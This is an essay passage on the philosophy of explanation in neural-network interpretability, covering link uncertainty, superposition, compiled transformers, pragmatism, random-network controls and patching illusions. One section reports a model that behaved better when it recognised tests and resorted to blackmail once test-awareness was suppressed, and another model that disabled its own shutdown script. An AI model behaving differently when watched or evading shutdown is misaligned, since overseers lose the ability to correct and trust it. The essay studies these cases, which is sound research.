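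Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, discusses simulations that reproduce a natural pattern, the bands of vegetation that look like stripes from the air in some dry regions. She found surprisingly little agreement about what separates how-possibly from how-actually explanations, and proposes that the answer depends on how abstractly we describe the thing to be explained. Her proposal suits neural networks well. For example, "The model records the type of the opening mark and copies it to the end of the string" could be a how-actually explanation of why the closing mark matches, while the account of which channels do the copying is still only a how-possibly one.

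### The likeliest and the loveliest explanation

Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) separates two meanings of "best". The best explanation can be the likeliest, meaning the one most probably true, or the loveliest, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton's example of a likely explanation that isn't lovely is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is almost certainly right but gives us almost no understanding. Conspiracy theories are often lovely without being likely, because they trace many unconnected events to one source.

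Lipton's distinction between loveliness and likeliness helps explain the appeal of an untested mechanism. An account of a network can be lovely before anyone has tested it, because loveliness depends on what the account would explain. Lipton also thought that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, but that is a further and more controversial claim, and someone who defends how-possibly explanations doesn't need it. They can say that a lovely account shows what an answer would look like, and use experiments to judge how likely it is.

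### Sullivan's link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* is the best-known application of these ideas to machine learning. Sullivan considers whether scientists can use a network to understand the world when they don't understand the network. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though coins stayed put when as few as 30% of their neighbours were of their own type.

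Schelling's model explained how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not why any real city was segregated, because nobody had shown that such preferences drove people's moves. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*. Limited evidence for that connection arrived about twenty years later. This evidence had nothing to do with how the model worked. Everyone already understood that, and anybody could run the model with coins or on a computer.

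Sullivan makes a similar argument about neural networks by comparing three that are equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, where the reasons for many of the correlations are unknown. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it was partly picking up grooming and the way people pose. The networks differ in how much they help us understand their subjects. Since they are equally opaque, Sullivan attributes this difference to how well evidence links each network to its subject.

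Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is plausible only for a weak kind of understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* reports their position that a how-actually explanation identifies the real mechanism, while a how-possibly explanation gives at most a weaker form of understanding. Räz and Beisbart also doubt that a network's link to the world is separate from how the network works. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, its link to the world is bad, and the way to discover this is to find out what the network is doing. This seems right, and it weakens Sullivan's comparison, because three equally opaque networks can't show what would happen if one were less opaque.

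Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, criticises Sullivan on different grounds. She thinks Sullivan overstates how far these networks provide even possible explanations. In her view, they are descriptive models with good evidence behind them, and the uncertainty is about the causal mechanism that produces the correlations they detect.

### When the network is the target

Sullivan and her critics discuss what we can learn from networks about diseases or cities. If the aim is to explain the network itself, the network becomes the target, and the model is whatever the researcher proposes or builds to explain it. Sullivan grants that not knowing how a network is implemented can prevent people from understanding how it works, so her argument doesn't support leaving the network unexamined. But her notion of link uncertainty still applies to the link between the researcher's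 model and the trained network.

That link is much easier to investigate than Schelling's, because a researcher can read and change any value in a neural network. Schelling could not rerun Chicago's history with residents who had different preferences, and Hodgkin and Huxley could not look at a sodium channel.

This access also makes "possible" ambiguous. In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, Verreault-Julien (2023) calls an explanation epistemically possible if our knowledge does not rule it out. A network's weights are all recorded and its behaviour follows from them, so a false account of its computation already conflicts with recorded facts. The account remains possible only in the sense that nobody has worked out the conflict. A claim about what an architecture could do is different, because a researcher can prove it by building one example.

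### Storing more features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most influential how-possibly explanation in interpretability. Some researchers had suggested that single neurons respond to several unrelated things because networks store more features than they have neurons, using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to test whether this could happen.

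Each network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, squeezes it into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and tries to recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*).

*W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, counting errors on important features more heavily. The researchers also controlled sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent, meaning its value is zero.

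The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. The network could store *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and read *x*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *x*₂ as ReLU(−*h*). Both readings are correct when only one feature is present. For example, if *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 0.6, *h* is −0.6 and the readings are 0 and 0.6. The scheme fails only when both features are present. If *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.4, the readings are 0.2 and 0.

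Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when present takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both matter equally, the average squared error of the shared scheme is *p*²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

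| Probability that a feature is present | Error if the features share | Error if one feature is stored alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing is about nine times better for rare features and four times worse for features that are always present. The trained networks followed this pattern. With five features and two numbers, a network whose features were always present kept only the two most important. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

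This is a how-actually explanation of the toy networks themselves, because Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, held the rest of the set-up fixed and saw the arrangement change. For language models, the result answered a question like Dray's before anyone had examined one. We can no longer argue that a layer with a thousand neurons can't hold more than a thousand features. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026), which is about human language, describes how a simplified model can lower our confidence in claims such as "*Y* is impossible without *X*", even if it resembles nothing real. The toy networks also showed that ordinary training can find the arrangement unaided, not just that a suitable set of weights exists.

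They did not explain why any particular neuron in a language model responds to unrelated things. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) describes another way this could happen. In small networks with enough neurons for every feature, one neuron sometimes came to represent two features because of chance in the starting weights. So a language model might have both rare features and neurons that respond to unrelated things without the rarity being the reason. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) makes the general point that a model can represent both the cause and the effect accurately and still only possibly explain, since the claim that one produces the other needs its own evidence.

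### Programs written into the weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language modeled on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Each RASP instruction corresponds to something a transformer's layers can do. Some instructions gather information from other positions in the text, as attention heads do, and others transform the value at a single position. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The weights aren't trained, so the programmer knows the mechanism exactly.

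For example, a RASP program can reverse a list such as *a b c d*, with the positions numbered from 0 to 3:

1. An attention head looks equally at every position and averages a value that is 1 at the start of the list and 0 elsewhere. The result is 1/4.
2. The next layer inverts this to get the length, 4.
3. Each position *i* computes 4 − 1 − *i*, the number of the position it should copy from. Position 0 gets 3, position 1 gets 2, and so on.
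4. A second attention head goes to that position and copies the letter, which gives *d c b a*.

The universal approximation theorems are an older and more general proof that networks can do such things. Roughly, they show that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. They guarantee that some network will reverse lists of a given length, but they don't show how. In terms of Brainard's distinction, the theorems show that reversal is possible, and the RASP program explains how it is possible for a transformer.

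It also explains something about how large a transformer the task requires. The second attention head can't select the right position until the length is available, so this program needs two layers of attention. Weiss and colleagues used such counts to predict the size each task would require, and when they trained smaller transformers, accuracy usually fell.

The program is only a candidate explanation for a trained transformer that reverses lists. If the training lists all had four letters, the network could reverse them without computing their length. It could learn a fixed table in which position 0 copies from position 3, position 1 from position 2, and so on. A compiled transformer, unlike the toy models of superposition, is no evidence that training would find the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues offer Tracr mainly as a way to test interpretability methods on a network whose mechanism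 is known.

### Are possible mechanisms cheap?

The obvious objection to this view is that possible mechanisms are too easy to come up with. Anyone who can program could write ten ways to reverse a list. In *Three Strategies*, Verreault-Julien makes the objection sharper by arguing that if an explanation is possible whenever our knowledge does not rule it out, then people who know less have more possible explanations. His example is the rare blood clots that followed some injections of the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021. A blood specialist suggested that the cause might be the virus that carries the vaccine, an additive, or something in the production process. A layperson could have suggested many more causes, but it would be strange to say that this gave them more explanatory insight.

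Verreault-Julien has three replies. We may know enough about how a model works at a high level to trust that it has picked out something relevant. We may know what is mathematically possible, as with the approximation theorems, without knowing what is causally possible. And some hypotheses are worth pursuing before there is much evidence for them. He admits that being worth pursuing is less clearly connected with truth. A hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is probably false.

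A better reply is that evidence rules out most possibilities, which can turn a how-possibly explanation into a plausible one. Craver lists what an account of a mechanism has to get right: when the behaviour occurs, what prevents it, what modifies it, what happens in unusual conditions, and any side effects. Side effects can distinguish mechanisms that otherwise account for the behaviour equally well. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves within the membrane. This apparently does nothing for the nerve impulse, but any model of how the channel actually works has to account for it. The mistakes that Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting model made on very long lists are a similar side effect.

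The trained network that reverses four-letter lists may have memorised the answers, which can be tested with a list it has never seen. If it reverses that list correctly, the table of positions and the RASP program both remain possible. They differ on *a b c d e*, where the program's answer begins with *e* and the table's with *d*. If the network's answer begins with *e*, a researcher can then look for the value that represents the length and, on the list *a b c d*, change it from 4 to 3. If the program is right, the first letter of the output should change from *d* to *c*. The architecture can also rule out the program. A network with one layer of attention can't run it, and neither can one whose positions can attend only to earlier text, because position 0 has to read the end of the list.

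After those tests, the program would be far more than one of ten ideas, because it would be more plausible that this network reverses lists because it computes their length. The claim that a transformer could do it that way was certain once someone compiled the program, and no experiment on the trained network could make it more or less certain. Suzuki and Sugawara place how-possibly and how-actually explanations on one continuum, which is reasonable if the continuum measures evidence that the mechanism is at work in the target, but misleading if it suggests that a possibility claim is a weakly supported claim about the network. The possibility claim is a different claim, often very well supported, and it explains how a transformer could reverse a list but not why this one does.

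## The view that prediction and control are enough

Realists and defenders of how-possibly explanations can agree that explaining why a particular network does something requires describing the mechanism it really uses. Pragmatists require only that an explanation let people predict and change the network's behaviour in the cases that matter to them. A pragmatist can therefore call a well-tested circuit an explanation even if some of its internal steps turn out to be wrong.

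### Van Fraassen on belief and explanation

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known defence of this attitude in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to his constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is correct. A physicist can accept and use the theory of electrons without deciding whether electrons exist.

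Van Fraassen's case rests partly on risk. Two theories that agree about everything observable will pass and fail the same tests, so someone who believes that one of them is true, and not just empirically adequate, takes on an extra chance of being wrong and gets no extra predictions. He answered the no-miracles argument by pointing out that scientists abandon theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories would be successful whether or not they were true. Keeping only the circuits that reproduce a network's output selects for success in the same way.

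Empirical adequacy is still a demanding standard, because it requires an explanation to be right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. A circuit that has matched the network on every prompt tested so far may not meet this standard.

It is less clear what counts as observable in a network. Van Fraassen meant what a person could perceive without instruments, which would exclude activations. But researchers can read any activation exactly, so a more natural version for networks treats activations and outputs, with and without interventions, as observable. A constructive empiricist can then suspend judgement about what an activation represents. They would believe that the "quote detector" is positive at quotation marks and that freezing it impairs the model, without believing that the model has a concept of a quotation mark.

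Van Fraassen also gave a pragmatic account of explanation, in which an explanation answers a why-question. The question's meaning depends on which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of answer they consider relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why Adam and not Eve, or why the apple and not a pear. Similarly, someone might ask why a model closed a string with a double quotation mark. The type of the opening mark answers the question if they mean why the model didn't use a single quotation mark, but it is irrelevant if they mean why the model didn't add another letter.

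On this account, explaining doesn't require truth. Van Fraassen pointed out that we say Newton's theory explained the tides while also saying that the theory is false. A realist can reply that Newton's theory is approximately true, which is all that realism requires. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more damaging objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), arguing that because van Fraassen doesn't limit what a questioner may consider relevant, almost anything can explain almost anything. If the questioner believes in astrology, the positions of the planets would explain why President Kennedy died when he did. Pragmatists about networks can set a limit by counting something as relevant only if it helps predict what happens when someone changes the network or its input.

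### Sparse autoencoders as instruments

Joshi and colleagues apply constructive empiricism to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to keep the sum close to the original activations while using few entries at a time. Researchers then label an entry, for example as "deception", by looking at the texts that activate it.

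Joshi and colleagues distinguish two standards for labeling a dictionary entry. A label is instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, for example if strengthening an entry labeled "deception" reliably makes the model more deceptive. It is ontologically faithful if it describes something the model really represents. A label can meet the first standard without meeting the second, because many different dictionaries score about equally well on the training objective. A constructive empiricist can use the entry to predict and steer the model without deciding whether it is one of the model's own concepts.

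A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes can identify parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with over 97% accuracy. But John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that similar probes can also learn labels assigned to words at random. So the accuracy doesn't show that BERT uses parts of speech, though a pragmatist may only want to read them off.

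Joshi and colleagues find the constructive empiricist's attitude liberating, but they think it requires researchers to be honest about what their tools achieve. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how much one reads into verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. A constructive empiricist could run the same experiments and describe the results with verbs that claim less.

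### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In early December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging the whole field by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

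The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it couldn't tell what an improvement on those measures meant. It learned more from testing a prediction that probes built from sparse-autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. The sparse-autoencoder probes mostly did not outperform the ordinary ones.

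Google DeepMind's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a steering vector, a direction in the activations, for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) used this case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to show a simple method beating more complex ones. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and Google DeepMind concludes that they didn't need a deeper one.

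However, they were using the vector to measure something, so it matters why the vector worked. Google DeepMind notes in a footnote that the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour directly. The team doubts that this happened, but says researchers should check for it. Both explanations fit the 8%, but they have different implications for situations that the model already takes to be real. In those situations, subtracting the vector should change little if it carries only the suspicion of being tested. The team also reports that several other vectors were equally good at stopping the model from mentioning tests, but didn't make it resort to blackmail. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about how the model would behave depending on which vector they used.

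The announcement is mostly about research priorities, and it doesn't require the view that a false explanation can genuinely explain. Another of its examples depends on finding a real cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team didn't trace a circuit, but their suspicion was still a claim about why the model disabled the script, and the new prompt tested that claim.

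### A dead salmon and a random network

Pragmatists also need to know when a successful prediction is meaningful. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. These analyses did not correct for the number of places tested. A scan covers thousands of places, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, many will pass.

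In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give a similar demonstration with a copy of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

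The probe's success need not be due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the activations still carry information about which words the sentence contained, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The pattern is real, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests would not prevent this mistake.

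Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with random ones. The researcher applies the same method to *B* networks with random weights and counts the number *k* that score at least as well as the trained network. The estimated probability of such a result from random computation is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

They used 20 random networks for each of three tasks. The first two used BERT, and the third used Pythia-160m, another small language model.

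| What the probe predicts | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Every layer does better | No layer passes, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech | More layers do better | Only the middle layers pass |
| Where a named place is | The word embeddings alone do better | The final layers pass |

With 20 random networks, *p* can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer therefore passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, and a layer that has learned something about sentiment could fail because one random network did well by chance. So the sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT's layers have learned nothing about sentiment. Testing all twelve layers with the simplest correction for multiple tests would require a *p* of about 0.004 or lower, which takes at least 239 random networks.

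For the third test, Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word, and randomised only the layers after them. Passing this test therefore means that the later layers make geography easier to read than random layers would. In general, a random-network control rules out only the possibility that training the randomised parts contributed nothing to the result. Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing dead-salmon results "a very low bar".

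They also have a more ambitious proposal, which treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation becomes a simplified model for answering questions about the network, and the researcher has to specify three things: a distribution *μ* over questions, a class *E* of permitted explanations, and a measure *D* of error. If *q*(*C*) is the network's actual answer to question *q*, and *Sₑ*(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* gives, the explanation's overall error is the average

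*L*(*e*) = 𝔼 [*D*(*q*(*C*), *Sₑ*(*q*))],

with *q* drawn from *μ*. For the quote-closing model, the questions might be how the output changes when someone freezes particular channels. The permitted explanations might be circuits of at most 12 nodes, and the error might be the difference in the predicted probability of a double quotation mark. Méloux and colleagues hold that there is no single correct explanation of a network, since people have different purposes. As on the realist view, the rest is an objective matter once someone has fixed these three choices.

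They want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as clinical researchers report confidence intervals. More data reduces only some of this uncertainty. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, each able to produce the behaviour alone. If the only test is whether a circuit gives the right output when run alone, "A does it" and "B does it" both get perfect scores, and a million more prompts won't distinguish between them.

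If the explanations must also predict what happens when someone removes a pathway, the one that includes both pathways has the smallest error. The first explanation predicts that removing A will destroy the behaviour, and the second predicts the same about B. Both are wrong because the behaviour survives the loss of either pathway alone. A pragmatist who asks enough questions about interventions will therefore require much of what a realist means by explanatory faithfulness. The two may still disagree about what to believe when no further intervention could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

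### Steering through a dormant pathway

Even a successful intervention can lead researchers to the wrong part of the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change activations only within a subspace, meaning along one or a few chosen directions. Researchers use these patches to control a model and to argue that the subspace holds a particular feature. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can control the model as intended even when the subspace doesn't hold that feature.

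A tiny network is enough to produce the effect. It has one input *x*, three hidden values and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The output always equals *x*, which reaches it through *h*₃. *h*₁ also encodes *x*, but the rest of the network doesn't use it, so it is causally disconnected from the output. *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 2 and patches in information from a run on the input 6, along the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ increase equally.

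1. The hidden values are (2, 0, 2) for the input 2 and (6, 0, 6) for the input 6.
2. The average of *h*₁ and *h*₂ gives the position along the patched direction. It is 1 in the first run and 3 in the second.
3. To raise the average from 1 to 3, the patch adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The hidden values become (4, 2, 2).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

The network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 6, even though *h*₃, which normally carries *x* to the output, is still 2. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the patched direction stores *x*. The patch took the difference between the two runs from a value that nothing uses and put it into a value that normally never changes. Patching *h*₁ alone or *h*₂ alone would not have changed the output.

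Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the successful control suggests a false account of how the network works. They conclude that it takes further evidence to show that a patched subspace is faithful, not that subspace patching is useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a method for finding illusions can reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

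An invented example shows how a check for illusions could go wrong. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *z*, and two hidden values, *h*₁ = *x* + *z* and *h*₂ = *x* − *z*, and it outputs *h*₁. Changing *x* alone moves both hidden values by the same amount, so the network stores *x* along the direction (1, 1). In one run, *x* is 2 and *z* is 1, which gives hidden values of (3, 1). In a second run, *x* is 6 and *z* is 5, which gives (11, 1). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1) changes *x* from 2 to 6 and leaves *z* at 1. The hidden values become (7, 5), and the output is 7, which is correct for *x* = 6 and *z* = 1.

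A suspicious researcher might notice that *h*₂ is disconnected from the output and patch only *h*₁. The output would then be 11, because the patch would also bring in the new value of *z*. The researcher might conclude that the original patch had worked only because it relied on a disconnected value, and reject a correct explanation.

The patch puts the second network in a state it can also reach without patching, since it produces (7, 5) when *x* is 6 and *z* is 1. The first network never reaches its patched state, (4, 2, 2), on any input. Researchers could therefore tell the two examples apart by comparing patched states with natural ones. In a large network, however, hardly any state occurs twice, so they would have to decide how unusual a state can be before they distrust the patch.

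A pragmatist who only wants to change the output on these inputs would be satisfied with either patch. Wu and colleagues aren't pragmatists in this sense, since they defend the method as a way of finding good explanations. They disagree with Makelov and colleagues about which successful patches support a claim about the network's internals.

### When control works for the wrong reason

The mistaken account of the first network can also cause practical trouble. Suppose *h*₁ records a different property, *w*, which happened to equal *x* in every test. The patch then changes the output by the difference in *w* between the two runs, which in the tests was the same as the difference in *x*. If *w* is 2 in both runs while *x* goes from 2 to 6, the patch leaves the output at 2. A patch on *h*₃ would still have produced 6.

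Leo Gao, one of the researchers who found the quote-closing circuit, makes this objection to the pragmatic approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to fixing broken software by switching settings until the program runs. Someone who does this has no idea when the fix will stop working, whereas someone who understands the fix is more likely to get a warning. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. Their examples are steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question.

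Pragmatists reply that they can demand success in new conditions and test for it. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking what would happen on different data, and warns about a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". In Méloux and colleagues' terms, the new conditions belong in the distribution of questions. Tests of this kind produced the disappointing results for sparse-autoencoder probes, and researchers could learn from those results without settling whether the features were real.

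This is a good reply for conditions that researchers can create. A test in which *w* and *x* differ would expose the faulty patch immediately. But somebody has to think of separating them, and tracing what *h*₁ records is a good way to discover that *w* exists. Researchers can't create some conditions at all. Google DeepMind says its real goals usually concern future models, which nobody can test yet. Transportability, the statistical theory of when a causal effect carries over from one setting to another, requires an account of how the settings differ, and a good score in the first setting doesn't provide one.

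Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee success in new conditions either, because an accurate account of how a network handles the tested inputs can miss a pathway that becomes active only on others. A commenter on Gao's post argued that nobody can be certain of an answer about a large model, because that would require showing that no hidden structure in it overturns the answer. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures. Even a partial account of the mechanism is useful to a pragmatist, though, because each internal step it includes suggests another way that new conditions could make the explanation fail, and so another test to run.

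## Criteria for choosing between rival explanations

Researchers often have to choose between explanations that have done equally well on every test so far. Scientists in this position appeal to explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or success with new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework lists such virtues for mechanistic interpretability. It combines ideas from probability theory, Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists choose theories, the physicist David Deutsch's work on what makes an explanation good, and Carl Hempel's view that explanations should cite general laws.

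To qualify, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace the causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. Those that qualify are then ranked by the virtues.

### What the virtues measure

In the formulas below, *E* is an explanation, *x* is the data its proposers had (observations *x*₁ to *xₙ*), and *y* is data that arrived later.

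Accuracy is the probability of the original data if the explanation is right:

P(*x* | *E*).

Co-explanation is how much more probable the explanation makes the observations together than it would if it treated them as unrelated:

log [P(*x* | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*xₙ* | *E*))].

For example, suppose a model correctly closes both a quotation mark and a bracket. One explanation is that a single component does both jobs and works half the time. A rival explanation is that two components do one job each, and each independently works half the time. Each success has a probability of 1/2 under both explanations, but the probability of both successes together is 1/2 under the first and 1/4 under the second. With base-2 logarithms, the single-component explanation therefore has log(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit, of co-explanation, and its rival has none.

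Fruitfulness is the probability of the later data:

P(*y* | *E*).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare accuracy to a machine-learning model's score on its training data, and fruitfulness to its score on test data. The account of the bracket-counting circuit was fruitful because it correctly predicted mistakes on very long lists.

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down for someone who already knows the background theory *B*:

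DL(*E*) = the length of *E* in bits, given *B*.

Finally, an explanation is hard to vary if nobody can improve it with a small edit. Its score is the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity *k*, which could be its description length:

hv(*E*) = log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*).

The explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Deutsch's example of an easy-to-vary explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But anyone could replace the characters and keep the predictions. If we explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, we can't change the details so freely.

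The formula only partly captures this idea. Replacing one goddess with another leaves the accuracy and complexity about the same, so the myth counts as easy to vary only if a variant can qualify by matching the original's score. The formula also uses only the original data, so adding a short patch to fit one awkward result can raise the score.

For such patches, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An added hypothesis *H* is ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward result but gets no support from the rest of the explanation, *E*, or from background knowledge, *B*. They measure this as P(*H*) − P(*H* | *E*, *B*), where a larger value means *H* is more ad hoc. Suppose the account of the quote-closing circuit failed on strings that contain an apostrophe. Adding "a different head handles apostrophes" would be ad hoc if nothing else suggested that such a head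 exists.

### When a longer explanation wins

Accuracy and simplicity often favour different explanations, and measuring both in bits makes it possible to add them up. One bit of misfit means that the explanation makes the data half as probable. The best explanation has the lowest total of length and misfit, which is the same as the highest value of hv. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
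|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 bits | 90 bits |
| Misfit with the original data | 20 bits | 5 bits |
| Total | 60 bits | 95 bits |
| Misfit with ten times the data | 200 bits | 50 bits |
| New total | 240 bits | 140 bits |

Explanation A gives the shorter total description at first because it is 50 bits shorter than B. But each further batch of data the size of the original takes 20 bits to encode with A and only 5 with B, so B gives the shorter total once there is more than about 3.3 times the original data. This assumes that both explanations fit the new items as well as the old ones and that the items are independent. Prompts from one template may not be independent, so ten times as many may contain little more evidence than the original set.

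The calculation is awkward for neural networks because, given enough inputs, it favors a full copy of the weights over any explanation that is even slightly inexact. The explanation loses a little per input on average, whereas the copy loses nothing. If the copy takes a billion bits and the explanation loses one bit per hundred inputs, the copy scores better after about 100 billion inputs. Biologists and physicists usually have limited data, but a researcher can run a network on as many inputs as their computing budget allows. The layer-by-layer definition of faithfulness also gives the raw arithmetic the best score.

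### Measures of simplicity that disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its description length, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it.

Parsimony and conciseness can rank sparse autoencoders differently. Suppose a dictionary of 1,024 entries needs 20 active entries to describe an activation, while a dictionary of 1,048,576 entries needs 15. The larger dictionary is more parsimonious because it uses fewer entries at a time. But identifying each active entry takes 20 bits with the larger dictionary and 10 bits with the smaller one. If recording an entry's strength takes another 8 bits, the description is 15 × 28 = 420 bits long with the larger dictionary and 20 × 18 = 360 bits long with the smaller one. The smaller dictionary is therefore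 more concise, even before we count the length of the dictionaries themselves.

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders for parsimony, but parsimony does not single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead stops features from splitting needlessly as the dictionary grows, and gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They also point out that parsimony depends on what counts as one thing. In an explanation, "the third layer" is a single item, although the layer may contain thousands of neurons.

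Ranking explanations by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates them, can reverse their ranking by conciseness. A table of all 144 sums of two hours on a clock face is longer than a list of 50 arbitrary pairs of numbers. But a one-line program can generate the table, while generating the arbitrary pairs probably requires a program about as long as the list. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and its value depends somewhat on the programming language. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues more broadly that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference.

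### Three criteria for circuits

Researchers have more specific criteria for circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three of them in a study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Let *F*(*M*) be the average amount by which the whole model *M* scores the right name above the wrong one, and *F*(*C*) the same quantity for a circuit *C* run alone.

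- Faithfulness: the circuit does about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For any set *K* of the circuit's parts, *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*).
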